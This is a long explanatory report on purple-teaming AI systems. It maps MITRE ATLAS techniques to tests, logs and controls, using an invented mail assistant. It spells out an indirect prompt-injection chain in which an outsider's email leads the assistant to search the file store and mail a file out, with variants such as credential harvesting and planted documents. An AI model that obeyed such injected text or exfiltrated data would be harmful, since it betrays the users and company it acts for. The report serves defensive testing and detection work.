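# Purple-teaming AI systems: mapping attack techniques to detections and security controls

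## Purple teaming and what it maps

Purple teaming tests computer security by having attackers and defenders work together. A red team, which attacks a system with its owner's permission, carries out a known attack technique. A blue team, which monitors and defends the system, checks what the logs recorded, which alerts fired and whether anything stopped the attack. The teams share plans and results while the attacks run, and use what they learn to improve detection and defence. The name comes from mixing red and blue.

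Security teams developed purple teaming for ordinary networks and applications, but it also suits systems built on machine-learning models, such as an assistant that reads mail and acts on it. Its lasting product is a mapping that links each attack technique to its tests, logs, detection rules, protective measures and latest result.

### Where the term comes from

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the red and blue team colours to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussian forces and red ones for the enemy. The RAND Corporation, an American think tank, kept the colours in its Cold War simulations, with red for the Soviet Union. In the 1980s the US National Security Agency began using red teams to look for weaknesses in classified computer systems.

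The term "purple team" was in use by November 2016, when a blog post called "The Purple Team Pentest" called for red teams to share their knowledge with blue teams. The security writer Daniel Miessler replied in *Purple Team Pentests Mean You’re Failing at Red and Blue* that a red team that does not share its knowledge is not a red team at all. In another essay, Miessler accepts that the two teams sometimes stop working well together and may then need help, but he wants purple teaming to remain something both teams do, not the job of a third team. SCYTHE's *Purple Team Exercise Framework v2* (2021), a guide from a company that sells attack-simulation software, is more open to a dedicated team. It describes organisations that start with a single exercise, then run one whenever they learn of a new technique, and some that eventually build a dedicated team. These sources disagree about staffing,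 but they agree that attackers should walk defenders through the attack.

The term now has a legal definition too. The European Union requires large banks, trading venues and similar firms to undergo threat-led penetration tests, in which authorised attackers imitate the groups most likely to target the firm. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) defines purple teaming as "a collaborative testing activity that involves both the testers and the blue team". The regulation follows TIBER-EU, the European Central Bank's (ECB) testing framework. The ECB's *Publication of TIBER-EU Purple Teaming Best Practices* (2022) came after more than 75 such tests, when participants were asking where purple teaming fitted in. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Purple Teaming Best Practices* were voluntary, but under its *TIBER-EU Purple Teaming Guidance* (2025) the exercise is mandatory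 in every test and must take place within ten weeks of the end of the attack phase.

### What a red-team test leaves out

In a conventional red-team test, the attackers work in secret, try to reach an agreed target and write a report at the end. The European Commission insists on secrecy because staff who knew about the test would be more alert than usual, which would change the result. Its definition of a blue team requires the team to be unaware of the test.

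A covert test is therefore good at showing whether defenders notice an attack that they do not expect. It is much weaker at showing why they missed one. Suppose the report states that the attackers copied a customer database and nobody reacted. The ECB lists several situations that could lie behind such a sentence, which the two teams might afterwards replay together, step by step, on the live systems:

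- the attack left no visible trace in the blue team's logs;
- the logs held a trace, but the blue team did not detect the attack;
- an alert fired, but nobody handled it properly;
- the blue team responded, but the response did not work;
- the response closed off the route, but the attackers still met their objective.

These failures need different fixes. A missing trace requires more logging, and a trace that nobody noticed requires a detection rule. If an alert went unhandled, the problem is procedure or staffing, and another rule will only make it worse.

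A red team's report could in principle draw such distinctions. *Red, Blue and Purple Teams* (Dale, 2019), a paper sponsored by a security vendor, recommends that red teams add advice on detection and response to their findings. But a red team working alone does not usually see the defenders' logs. Dale describes a blue team that shared its screen with the attackers, who then took ten minutes to recognise a suspected vulnerability as a false positive, rather than the hours it would otherwise have taken. This is a single anecdote without measurements, but it is plausible that sharing helps, because each side has only part of the evidence.

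Because defenders in a purple exercise know that an attack is coming, the exercise cannot show whether they would have caught it without warning. The ECB therefore places the purple exercise after the secret phase and does not accept it as a replacement. During the secret phase, the teams cooperate only as a last resort, for instance when the defenders have caught the attackers and the test would otherwise end early. One way to continue is "catch-and-release", in which the blue team reports what it has detected, the red team confirms that the activity was its own, and the blue team then releases the account or machine it had locked.

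Teams can work together and still not fix the problems they find. SCYTHE's *Purple Team Exercise Framework*, now in its fourth version, opens with the complaint that teams run exercises, generate a report and file it away. SCYTHE gives no figures and sells services that address the problem, but the complaint is plausible. This failure is the main reason to keep a mapping that somebody must update after every exercise.

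A small case study by Jardine (2020), published by the security firm F-Secure, shows such a record in use. The target was a company's file-sharing portal. Jardine and his colleagues wrote thirteen test cases, seven in which a user tries names, passwords or files in bulk and six in which a user submits hostile input. For each, they recorded "yes", "no" or "partially" for whether the application logged the attack, alerted anyone and responded. In the first round, all six hostile-input tests left only partial log entries, without timestamps or useful detail, and none produced an alert or a response. The developers then moved most of the logs into one central store and added alert rules, and a second round of tests checked the improvement.

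Jardine worked with the developers rather than the blue team because, at that stage, only the developers knew what the application could log. The same will probably be true of many AI products. He also did not use the techniques in ATT&CK, the non-profit MITRE's catalogue of attacker behaviour against ordinary computer systems, because few of them fitted an application. MITRE now keeps a separate catalogue for AI systems, called ATLAS.

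### How the word reached machine learning

*Color Teams for Machine Learning Development* (2021) was an early proposal to add a purple team to model development. The team would work with the red and blue teams to understand how attackers could reach a model, and to protect the model and its datasets.

Meta made the word better known in December 2023 with Purple Llama, a project that publishes open tools for language model safety. The first release paired a benchmark, CyberSecEval, with Llama Guard, a guardrail (a filter that checks a model's inputs or outputs and can block them). CyberSecEval measured how often models suggested insecure code or helped with cyberattacks, and *Can LLMs be Fooled?* (2024) cites it as an example of purple teaming for language models. Meta added prompt-injection tests to the benchmark in 2024, and in 2025 it released LlamaFirewall, a set of guardrails for models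 that act through tools. These tools are useful in a purple-team exercise, but running the benchmark does not involve a blue team watching its own logs. The project is "purple" only in that it offers both attack tests and defences.

*Organization Matters* (2025), a qualitative study of red teaming for generative AI, found that the same people inside companies often hold both red and blue duties. One participant described a team that monitored an app's data every day and also assigned areas of the app for simulated attacks. This is a form of cooperation, but someone who searches the logs for their own attack knows exactly where to look, which makes detection look better than it is.

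### The mail assistant

The running example from here on is an invented system in which a company gives its staff an assistant built on a language model. The assistant reads incoming mail, searches the company's file store and can send mail. It is an agent, meaning a model that can act through tools, and it has the same access rights as the employee using it.

The attack runs as follows:

1. An outsider sends an employee an email that looks like a routine enquiry. Part of its text addresses the assistant and asks for a certain file.
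2. The employee asks the assistant to summarise the new mail.
3. The assistant reads the email, and the model treats the outsider's text as instructions.
4. The assistant finds the file in the file store and sends it to the outsider.
5. The employee receives a summary, which may not mention the file at all.

The technique is prompt injection, in which text makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions. It is indirect here because the text arrives in content the model reads, not from the person using the assistant. In an exercise, the red team would use a dummy file and its own outside mailbox.

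The employee clicked on nothing, and the assistant broke no access rule, since it is allowed to read that file and send mail. Jardine had the same problem with the portal's internal users, who had permission to open every file. A thief among them would never trigger an "access denied" entry, so the sign to look for was a pattern of permitted actions, such as a hundred downloads in an hour.

### What changes when the target contains a model

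Most software keeps instructions and data separate, or can be made to. For example, a database can accept a query and a customer's name separately, so that nothing typed into the name field can run as a command. A language model, however, receives the developer's instructions, the employee's request and the outsider's email as one stretch of text, and determines what to do next from all of it. Developers can mark where the email begins and train the model not to follow instructions in it. This makes attacks fail more often, but the model has only learned a tendency to ignore those instructions, so some attacks can still succeed.

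The same input can also give different outputs. A model typically builds its answer piece by piece, choosing each piece at random from likely continuations, so an email that fails on one attempt may succeed on the next. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, advise red teams to design tests that capture this nondeterminism, which in practice means running each test repeatedly.

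A model by itself only produces text. Harm comes when the software around it uses tools to turn some of that text into actions, here a search of the file store and an outgoing email. A blue team that reads only the assistant's replies could see a good summary and miss the theft.

Sinha and colleagues note that many well-known weaknesses in AI systems have no known fix. Researchers have studied images altered to fool classifiers for over a decade, but have made little progress in making classifiers robust to them. Ordinary computing has a few similar flaws, such as Spectre, a class of weaknesses in modern processors. Engineers manage them by blocking known attacks and adding layers of defence. If nobody can patch prompt injection out of the model, security depends much more on detecting attacks and limiting what they can reach, both of which a purple-team exercise tests.

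The skills for this have developed separately in AI and conventional red teaming. Sinha and colleagues draw on a review of 99 papers on AI red teaming and 69 on conventional red teaming. All of the AI papers described an attack on an AI component, which none of the conventional papers did, but no AI paper reported the scanning and vulnerability analysis that conventional teams do first. The attack on the mail assistant requires both kinds of knowledge because it passes through a model, a file store and a mail server.

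### Attacks on AI and attacks with AI

This report covers only attacks on AI, which target a model or a system built around one. It excludes attacks with AI, where the attacker only uses a model as a tool, for example to write convincing fraudulent mail to a company that may own no AI system. An attack can be both, as when an outsider has a chatbot draft the email that hijacks the mail assistant. This still counts as an attack on AI in the mapping, because the logs and defences under test belong to the assistant.

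It is easy to confuse AI as a target with AI as an attacker's tool. SCYTHE advertises coverage of "AI and ML attack surfaces", which are targets, but in the next sentence justifies it by the spread of AI-enabled techniques among attackers, which are tools. A company that rehearses only against machine-written fraud could learn nothing about the security of its own AI assistant.

### One row of the mapping

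A *tactic* is what the attacker wants at one stage of the attack, such as getting data out of the company. A *technique* is a catalogued way of achieving that goal, and an *implementation* is one behaviourally distinct way of carrying out the technique. Instructions in the body of an email and instructions inside an attached document are two implementations of indirect prompt injection, and a defence may catch one and miss the other. Sinha and colleagues similarly recommend that reports treat the unpatchable weakness as a class and each specific way of exploiting it as a separate vulnerability.

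*Telemetry* means the logs and events that a system records. A *detection rule* is a query or classifier that raises an alert when telemetry meets stated conditions. A *security control* is a measure that prevents, detects, limits or helps recover from an attack. A detection rule is strictly one kind of control, but the mapping lists it separately because an alert raised after a file has been stolen is much less useful than a control that blocks the theft.

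Here is a complete row for the mail assistant after a first test. Every entry is invented.

| Part of the row | Entry |
|---|---|
| Technique | Indirect prompt injection |
| Implementation | Instructions to the assistant in the body of an email from outside the company |
| Test | The red team sends the email to a test account; a tester asks the assistant to summarise new mail; a dummy file waits in the file store |
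| Telemetry | Log entries for reading mail, searching files and sending mail, each with time, session and recipient |
| Detection rule | Draft, not yet live: alert when the assistant reads outside mail and then, in the same session, sends an attachment to an outside address |
| Security control | Planned: the employee must approve any attachment to an outside address |
| Result | The file reached the outside mailbox. Logged: yes. Alert: no. Blocked: no |
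| Date | 14 September 2026 |
| Owner | Head of detection |

The result line follows Jardine's scheme, but with "blocked" in place of his broader "responded". SCYTHE prefers a grade from 0 to 5, which makes it easier to score coverage across many rows but hides which part failed. In the ECB's terms, this result is an attack that the logs recorded but the blue team did not detect. The next step is to finish the rule, since more logging would not have helped.

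The entry also rests on a single run, which proves that the attack can work but not how often it does. A later reader can use the date to identify which version of the assistant the teams tested, which matters because a new model may respond differently to the same email. The owner is the person who must deploy the rule and request a retest.

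## Choosing the attack techniques to test

The mail assistant's mapping has one row so far, and ATLAS has enough techniques to fill more than a hundred. Each technique may need several tests, one for each implementation. Many don't apply to a mail assistant, and a team that worked through the rest in catalogue order might spend its first exercise on attacks that nobody has ever used. The teams have to choose techniques based on what the system can do and what its logs already show, as well as on the catalogue.

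### What ATLAS contains

MITRE arranges ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems) as a matrix, with a column for each tactic and its techniques underneath. Most of the 16 tactics share their names with tactics in ATT&CK, such as Initial Access, Collection and Exfiltration (getting data out). Two are specific to AI. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) defines AI Model Access as an attacker's attempt to gain some level of access to a model. AI Attack Staging covers preparing an attack on a particular model, for instance by building a substitute model to practise on.

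A technique can belong to more than one tactic. PromptRiskDB's *AI Agent Tool Invocation*, a page in a third-party copy of the ATLAS data, lists the use of an agent's tools under both Execution and Privilege Escalation. Both fit because the attacker gets an action to run and gains the use of the agent's permissions.

Some techniques have sub-techniques. MITRE's entry on prompt injection against large language models, *LLM Prompt Injection* (AML.T0051), has three: direct, indirect and triggered. In a direct injection, the attacker gives the instructions to the model. The email attack on the mail assistant is an indirect injection (AML.T0051.001). In a triggered injection, a user's action or a system event sets off the instructions. An email with instructions for the assistant to wait until the employee next mentioned invoices would probably count as triggered.

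ATLAS also contains mitigations, which outline security controls, and case studies, which describe a real incident or a demonstration as a sequence of techniques. The case studies are more useful for choosing tests because they show which techniques occur together.

The catalogue has grown quickly. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) gives its size at the September 2025 release, and *MITRE ATLAS explained*, a guide from the security vendor Vectra AI, gives its size at the November release. A copy of the May 2026 data in AICSR's *MITRE ATLAS* (2026) has 16 tactics and 101 techniques. The most recent full count is in *What Is MITRE ATLAS?* (2026), published in August by EC-Council, which sells security training.

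| Date | Tactics | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Mitigations | Case studies | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 15 | 66 | 46 | 26 | 33 | MITRE |
| November 2025 | 16 | 84 | 56 | 32 | 42 | Vectra AI |
| August 2026 | 16 | 170, probably with sub-techniques | In the 170 | 35 | 57 | EC-Council |

EC-Council calls all 170 entries "techniques", but there were 101 techniques in May, so its count probably includes sub-techniques. If so, there are now about 70 sub-techniques, and the combined total has grown by half in eleven months.

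MITRE now releases a new version of ATLAS every month, according to *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026), a post from MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense (CTID). The newest data file on MITRE's site is version 2026.07, but it has the same modification date as the May release, 27 May 2026, so a mapping should identify the release by version number, not by date.

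Since September 2025, each technique has also had a maturity level, which MITRE defines as the level of evidence behind its use. There are three:

- *Feasible* means that the technique has worked in research or an academic setting.
- *Demonstrated* means that a red team or researcher has made it work against a realistic AI system.
- *Realized* means that attackers have used it in a real incident.

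These labels are useful but rough. PromptRiskDB, the third-party copy, lists prompt injection and stealing data through an agent's tools as realized, but AI Agent Tool Invocation as only demonstrated. That can't be quite right, since stealing data through an agent's tools requires invoking them. Each label probably reflects only the case studies tagged with that technique, so it is safer to read "demonstrated" as "at least demonstrated".

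### Detection content in ATT&CK and ATLAS

For ordinary computer systems, a blue team can start from published advice on detection. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) lists 703 detection strategies and 1,770 analytics for enterprise systems in ATT&CK v20, released in October 2026. A detection strategy describes the behaviour that would reveal a technique, and its analytics turn that description into conditions for a particular platform, such as Windows. ATT&CK has 227 enterprise techniques and 479 sub-techniques, 706 in total, so there are almost as many strategies as entries to detect.

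ATLAS appears to have no comparable detection strategies. EC-Council describes four components: tactics, techniques, case studies and mitigations. The introduction to MITRE's data repository, as reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *mitre-atlas/atlas-data*, lists the same four and some unspecified "other data". That introduction accompanies an older file format, so a recent release could have added detection content. But in May 2026, Cunningham and Dotter listed new techniques, mitigations and case studies among their project's contributions, and no detection strategies.

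The closest thing to a detection is AI Telemetry Logging, a mitigation that PromptRiskDB lists for prompt injection. It recommends keeping logs but does not describe what an attack looks like in them.

MITRE's D3FEND, a catalogue of defensive measures, does not fill the gap either. It connects attacks to defences through "artifacts", the files, processes and other digital objects that both touch. The MITRE page for prompt injection lists no artifacts yet, and neither do D3FEND's pages for several of the agent techniques.

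An ATLAS technique usually takes the blue team more work than an ATT&CK technique. If the red team lists the accounts on a Windows server, the defenders can look up what to search for, but they have to work that out themselves if the red team hijacks a mail assistant. Three or four ATLAS techniques may therefore be enough for a first exercise.

### What the other catalogues are for

ATT&CK covers the ordinary steps before and after the attack on the model. Suppose the mail assistant sends the outsider a file that contains a password, and the outsider uses it to log in to the company's network. The login doesn't involve AI, and ATT&CK has had an entry for the abuse of valid accounts for years. ATLAS has one too, because MITRE copied some ordinary techniques from ATT&CK. When both catalogues contain a step and the target is an ordinary system, the ATT&CK entry is the better choice because it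 includes detection advice.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has a draft attack taxonomy, SP 2400-102 (November 2026), that is useful here for its precise terms. Red and blue teams can easily mean different things by "prompt injection". One team may include a user who persuades a chatbot to break its own rules, while the other counts only instructions from a third party. They should agree on a definition before the exercise, or they will later disagree about which tests passed.

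OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on application security, keeps ranked lists of risks for language model applications and for agents. These risks are broader than techniques. For example, "excessive agency" means that an application has more tools, permissions or freedom to act than its job requires. This describes the mail assistant's problem very well, but a red team can't run it as a test. The lists are more useful as a final check. If a major OWASP risk applies to the system and none of the chosen techniques tests for it, the teams have probably missed something.

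Thoughtworks' *MITRE ATLAS* (2026), an entry in the software consultancy's regular review of technologies, recommends ATLAS mainly as a shared vocabulary. The company has seen teams without one overlook risks or treat them as a box-ticking exercise. But the entry rates ATLAS "Assess", meaning it is worth exploring. ATLAS should therefore supply most of the names in the mapping, and the other catalogues should supply the rest.

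### From a diagram to a ranked list

The selection has four steps:

1. Draw the system, with every source of text that the model reads, every tool it can use and every place its output can go.
2. List the catalogued techniques that could reach the system as drawn.
3. Rank them by evidence of use, possible harm and present visibility.
4. Join the highest-ranked techniques into a scenario.

The drawing should show whose permissions each tool uses and mark every point where an outsider's text can enter. The mail assistant has at least three such points: the body of an email, an attachment, and any document in the file store that came from outside. The last is easy to forget because a supplier's attachment looks internal once an employee saves it to the store.

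In the second step, the teams go through the matrix one tactic at a time and write down why an attacker can or cannot use each technique against the system. MITRE publishes ATLAS data for a version of ATT&CK Navigator, a web application for annotating the matrix, so the teams can record their decisions there.

An anonymous online guide to the catalogue, *MITRE ATLAS*, criticizes ATLAS for focusing heavily on traditional attacks on machine learning, such as corrupting a model's training data. A company that builds on a model rented from a supplier can do nothing about most of these attacks, and its staff may find the matrix overwhelming. The criticism is fair on a first reading of ATLAS, but it is less serious once the drawing exists, because the teams can use it to set aside a large part of the matrix within an hour or so. A technique that the teams cannot test could still affect the company.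 If only the supplier can address it, the teams should record it as the supplier's responsibility and ask the supplier about it.

The third step uses three judgements. *Evidence of use* starts from the technique's ATLAS maturity level, adjusted for the company's own incidents. *Possible harm* depends on the permissions shown in the drawing. An injected instruction that is only a nuisance in a chatbot with no tools can lead to data theft in an assistant that can send files. *Present visibility* is how much of the attack the company would see in its existing logs and alerts if it happened tomorrow.

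The team should normally rank a technique higher if defenders have poor visibility into it, because a purple-team exercise exists to find out what defenders can see. But if everyone already knows that a tool writes no logs, the team should turn on logging before testing it, because an attack would only confirm the gap.

Scoring each judgement from 1 to 5 and multiplying the scores turns three guesses into a number that looks like a measurement. Ready-made scores are general, so they can't reflect whether a particular assistant can send mail. PromptRiskDB, for example, gives data theft through an agent's tools a priority score of 229, against 118 for prompt injection. In the mail assistant, that ranking would not matter, because the theft can't begin until the injection works.

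A cruder rule is easier to defend. Techniques that could do serious harm and have at least been demonstrated go first, starting with the least visible. Techniques that could do serious harm but are only feasible come next, and those that could do only minor harm come last. This rule favours published attacks, but a new kind of agent may be open to attacks that nobody has yet tried. Letting the red team choose one technique in each exercise would partly make up for this.

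### The mail assistant's techniques

The next table applies the procedure to the invented mail assistant. The technique names and identifiers are real, but the judgements about harm, visibility and priority are invented.

| Technique | Route in the mail assistant | Harm | Visibility now | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect prompt injection (AML.T0051.001) | Email body, attachment or stored document | Serious: it opens the way to the rest | Reading mail leaves a log entry; no alert | First scenario |
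| AI Agent Tool Invocation (AML.T0053) | Any tool call that the attacker causes | Depends on the tool | Log entries; no alert | Part of the first scenario |
| Collection through AI Agent Tools (AML.T0085.001) | Search of the file store | Serious | Log entries; no alert | First scenario |
| Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation (AML.T0086) | Email to an outside address | Serious | Log entries; no alert | First scenario |
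| AI Agent Tool Credential Harvesting (AML.T0098) | Search for passwords in files and mail | Serious | Log entries; no alert | Second scenario |
| AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning (AML.T0099) | Outside document saved in the file store | Serious | No record of where a stored document came from | Second scenario, after a logging fix |
| Discovery of Tool Definitions (AML.T0084.001) | Question to the assistant about its tools | Minor by itself | None, as no tool runs | Later |
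| AI Agent Tool Poisoning (AML.T0110) | Only after a break-in at the company or a tool's supplier | Serious | Unknown | Discuss with the tools' owners |
| Data Destruction via AI Agent Tool Invocation (AML.T0101) | None: the assistant cannot delete anything | None at present | Not applicable | Ruled out |

Some of these entries match the assistant's capabilities almost exactly. MITRE's *Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation* includes sending data by email, with an attacker's inbox as one possible destination. MITRE's *AI Agent Tool Credential Harvesting* lists document stores and email providers as places where an agent may find passwords, and this assistant has access to both. Credential harvesting ranks below document theft only because the first scenario tests the same search tool, and the teams will learn most of what they need from that test.

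MITRE's *AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning* covers content that an attacker plants where an agent's tool will later retrieve it. The content may include injected instructions or just false information. False information needs separate consideration because a guardrail that looks for instructions would miss it. If an attacker put a forged price list in the file store, for example, the assistant would quote the wrong price.

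In MITRE's *Tool Definitions* entry, the attacker learns which tools an agent has, and therefore whether the agent is worth attacking. This does little harm, and an outsider could often get the same facts from the product's brochure. The technique is on the test list because it leaves no trace in a log that records only tool calls.

The last two entries need a reason as well as a "no". In MITRE's *AI Agent Tool Poisoning*, an attacker alters the tool itself, for example its description or hidden logic, to keep a lasting influence over the agent. An outsider who can only send email can't do that here, though this would change if the company connected the assistant to tools from unknown publishers. MITRE's *Data Destruction via AI Agent Tool Invocation* requires a tool that can change or delete data, which this assistant lacks. That reason belongs in the mapping, because a developer may later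 add a "tidy my mailbox" feature without knowing that the technique was ruled out because the assistant had no such tool.

The identifiers match those in D3FEND, which republishes ATLAS techniques without stating which release it uses. A team should check each one against the current ATLAS file before using it, because some published identifiers are wrong. For example, a documentation page also titled *MITRE ATLAS* labels prompt injection AML.T0024 instead of AML.T0051, in a machine-readable code sample that readers are likely to copy. A mapping with the wrong number would record test results under another attack, and automated coverage reports would repeat the error unnoticed.

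### Joining techniques into a scenario

A technique tested alone shows whether defenders can see one action. Real attacks consist of several, and the actions may look harmless until someone puts them together. The first scenario for the mail assistant therefore has three links:

1. An email from outside brings instructions to the model (AML.T0051.001).
2. The assistant searches the file store for the dummy file (AML.T0085.001).
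3. The assistant sends the file to the red team's outside mailbox (AML.T0086).

*AI Agent Tool Invocation* applies to both the second and third links but does not have a link of its own. It is MITRE's general entry for using an agent's access to run its tools, and it mentions retrieving sensitive information as one possible result. *AI Agent Tools* describes the narrower case of getting data through those tools. If a team tags one file search with both and then counts tags, a single test appears to cover two techniques. It is better to give each link one main identifier, chosen by what the attacker wants at that point, and to note the others beside it.

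Even the first link in the chain can be mapped in more than one way. A student exercise published by BUBT, a university in Bangladesh, maps the hidden instruction to Initial Access when the attacker plants it and to Execution when the assistant follows it. This distinction is useful in practice because a mail filter could catch the instruction on arrival, but only a record of the model's behaviour would show that the assistant followed it. The exercise also recorded each stage against the matrix while the attack ran, which, according to the write-up, made the whole chain visible before anyone chose a mitigation.

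If the model ignores the email, the later links in the chain never happen, and the teams don't learn whether they would detect the theft. The red team should therefore design each link so that the exercise can also start there. To start at the third link, a tester can ask the assistant to send the dummy file to the outside mailbox. The teams must not count this as a prompt injection, but it produces the outgoing email that the blue team wants to look for.

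The second scenario uses a file of dummy passwords instead of the document and continues outside the assistant with a login to a test account. From the login onward, the teams use ATT&CK.

### Techniques that many attacks share

Once a team has several scenarios, it can look for techniques that recur across them. MITRE did this with real incidents in February 2026, when it investigated OpenClaw, an open-source agent that acts on its users' systems without continuous human oversight. MITRE (2026) mapped critical incidents reported by the AI security community to ATLAS techniques and identified mitigations. *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) explains that MITRE then drew the flow of each attack and looked for "chokepoint" techniques, which attackers rely on. *OpenClaw attacks* (2026), by Adversa AI, which has its own OpenClaw security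 tool, counts four attack cases and seven new techniques.

The same method works on a small scale for the mail assistant. An outsider's instructions can enter in three ways (email body, attachment or stored document), and the outsider can be after two things (a confidential document or a password), which makes six paths. A test that uses only the email body and a confidential document covers one of them. All six pass through an outgoing email, the only way out in the drawing, so a test of that step is relevant to every path.

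This reasoning depends on the drawing being right. If the employee's screen automatically loads images from outside addresses in the assistant's replies, the image requests could also carry data out. Sending mail would then no longer be a chokepoint, and a team that had put all its effort there would miss the other route.

Four cases are also too few to establish which techniques attackers generally prefer. They include only OpenClaw incidents that someone noticed and thought worth reporting, and a technique could recur because researchers were all looking at the same flaw. The investigation is useful to other teams mainly for its method, though it also suggests some techniques to test on similar agents.

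Chokepoints are good places for detailed logs and controls, but an alert there usually needs a further condition, like the one in the mail assistant's draft rule. Every attack on the assistant's tools passes through a tool call, but so does every legitimate request. An alert on every tool call would catch all these attacks, but it would also produce more false alarms than the blue team could handle.

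### Where the catalogues lag or miss things

Catalogues of known attacks always lag somewhat behind new ones, and ATLAS was slow to cover agents. In the autumn of 2025, Zenity, a company that secures AI agents, worked with MITRE to add what Zenity calls the first 14 techniques and sub-techniques focused on agents. Until then, a team with a mail assistant could find prompt injection in ATLAS but little about what a hijacked agent does next.

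MITRE has since expanded ATLAS through a project that Cunningham and Dotter describe, which contributed more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, over 10 mitigations and over 20 case studies. The project also helped produce the first ATLAS "rapid response" report, a quicker format for new incidents. Its members include banks, security vendors, Microsoft and a hospital company, so attacks on large companies' assistants will probably enter the catalogue sooner than attacks on, say, a school's homework tutor.

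A more basic objection is that lists of techniques leave out what makes an attack dangerous. The best evidence for this comes from a study by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The study tested whether a list of techniques can distinguish a dangerous attacker from an ordinary one. It covers cases where people used Claude to attack other targets, and it uses ATT&CK rather than ATLAS, so it can't show which techniques threaten a mail assistant.

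Anthropic examined 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Help Net Security's *AI is helping low-skill hackers pull off advanced cyberattacks* (2026) reports that the researchers mapped 13,873 actions to 482 techniques in ATT&CK v18, covering all 14 of its tactics. (The 482 must include sub-techniques, as even v20 has only 227 top-level techniques.) According to IT-Online's *What Anthropic learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyberthreats* (2026), which reprints Anthropic's summary, 560 accounts (67.3%) used AI to prepare for attacks, such as by writing malware. Only 54 (6.5%) used it to help move through a network they had already broken into.

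The number of techniques an actor used was a weak indicator of skill. IT-Online reports that the least skilled actors used about 16 on average and the most skilled about 20. An espionage campaign that Anthropic disrupted in November 2025 received the maximum risk score of 100, although it used only 30 techniques. TechRadar's *The most dangerous attacker of the past year looked completely ordinary*, by an employee of a company that sells software for handling log data, concludes from this that defenders should look at how attackers combine and order their techniques.

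The headline goes too far, because thirty techniques is 50% more than the average for the most skilled group, even if many medium-risk actors used a similar number. The conclusion is still reasonable. TechRadar notes that administrators routinely list accounts and connect to other machines. These actions suggest an attack when they happen in quick succession and end with data staged for exfiltration. The same is true of the mail assistant's permitted actions.

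Anthropic also found that the share of actors it rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second. This is limited evidence that attackers became more dangerous, because Anthropic chose accounts for which it had enough detail, saw only users of its own models and applied its own risk score. Better investigation could also have raised the share.

Every observed action fitted a category in the ATT&CK catalogue, but the researchers thought ATT&CK still missed something. Help Net Security lists the missing behaviours as an AI running a whole attack by itself, changing course in real time, and carrying out steps without a human. It isn't clear that any of these is a technique, since a technique is a way of doing one thing and these are ways of deciding what to do next. A defender may see the same login and file copy whether a person or a model chose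 them, though perhaps much closer together if it was a model.

MITRE has also started to respond in ATT&CK. Version 20 adds "AI-focused and AI-enabled" techniques and a campaign entry on an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure. The campaign entry may be more useful than the new techniques, since it can record how an attacker combined techniques. ATLAS case studies do the same for attacks on AI.

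A purple team can map an attack before either catalogue lists it. If the red team gets into the mail assistant using a technique that has no identifier, the attack should go into the mapping under a plain local name, with the nearest ATLAS technique noted beside it. MITRE accepts proposals for new techniques and case studies, so the row may get an identifier later.

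## Recording what the model and its tools do

Before the teams write a rule to catch the first scenario, they should check what the mail assistant records. If the assistant never logs who received an email, no rule on its logs can distinguish an email carrying a stolen file from a routine reply.

### Logging first, then alerts

Jardine worked in this order on the file-sharing portal, checking logs before alerts, in the case study that the security firm WithSecure now hosts. The developers warned him early on that their logs were fairly detailed but that nobody had designed them for security. The first round of tests exposed several specific problems:

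- The access, audit and proxy logs stayed on the machines that wrote them, and no shared identifier connected entries from the same request.
- One counter covered both wrong passwords and wrong one-time codes, and it went back to zero whenever an account came unlocked. Nobody could tell from it whether an attacker had already got past the password.
- Some requests for non-existent pages showed the user a "not found" message but went into the log as successes. A search for "not found" errors would have missed an attacker who was guessing page addresses.
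- The portal had defences against username guessing, but its logs could not show one source trying many names. Even a successful defence gave the blue team no warning.

By the second round, the developers had added timestamps, source addresses and shared identifiers. Every test now left at least a partial record, and about half of those that had previously left partial records now left full ones. Alerts covered only the bulk-guessing tests. The plan for hostile input was to install a web application firewall, which recognises common attacks, and use it only to produce logs.

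Jardine found that new alerts were trivial to add once the logs were in one searchable place, and the developers added several during the second round. This is one application, described by a consultant who tests such systems for a living, but the finding should also apply to AI assistants, whose developers also tend to write logs for debugging.

### What each record can show

An AI system can produce eight kinds of record useful for detecting attacks. In the table, *system prompt* means the developer's standing instructions to the model.

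| Record | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and outputs | Injected instructions; secrets in a reply | Whether a tool then did anything |
| Retrieved documents and their origin | A planted document that reached the model | Whether the document changed the answer |
| Tool calls with arguments | Which file left, and who received it | Why the model made the call |
| Guardrail decisions | Blocked attempts, and near misses if the log includes scores | Text that never passed through the guardrail |
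| Identity and session | Unusual activity by one account; which events belong together | That an outsider is steering an honest employee's session |
| Model and prompt version | Whether a failure began with an update | The attack itself |
| Changes to model or guardrail settings | Someone switching off a filter or rewriting the system prompt | Changes on the model provider's side |
| Process and network events on the host machine | Programs that an agent starts; connections to unfamiliar addresses | The text that led to them |

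An injection attack is easy to blame on the wrong person. The session belongs to an employee who only asked for a summary, so an alert that names the employee could lead the blue team to investigate them. The log should identify both the employee and the assistant that acted for them. An example event from OWASP does part of this by listing the actor's type as "AI Agent".

A document's origin is often recorded somewhere, but not in the assistant's logs. When an employee saves a supplier's attachment to the file store, the mail server has a record that it came from outside, but the file store records only who saved it. To fix the logging in the second scenario, the document needs an origin label that is attached when the employee saves the file, stays with the document, and appears in the log whenever the assistant retrieves it.

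The assistant's own software writes most of these records, so an attacker who took over that software could stop or falsify them. Host events and mail server logs come from other systems, so defenders can check the assistant's records against them. Host events are especially useful for agents that run code, but they would add little for the mail assistant, which starts no new programs and sends stolen files through the company's normal mail server.

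### Poisoned training data and copied models

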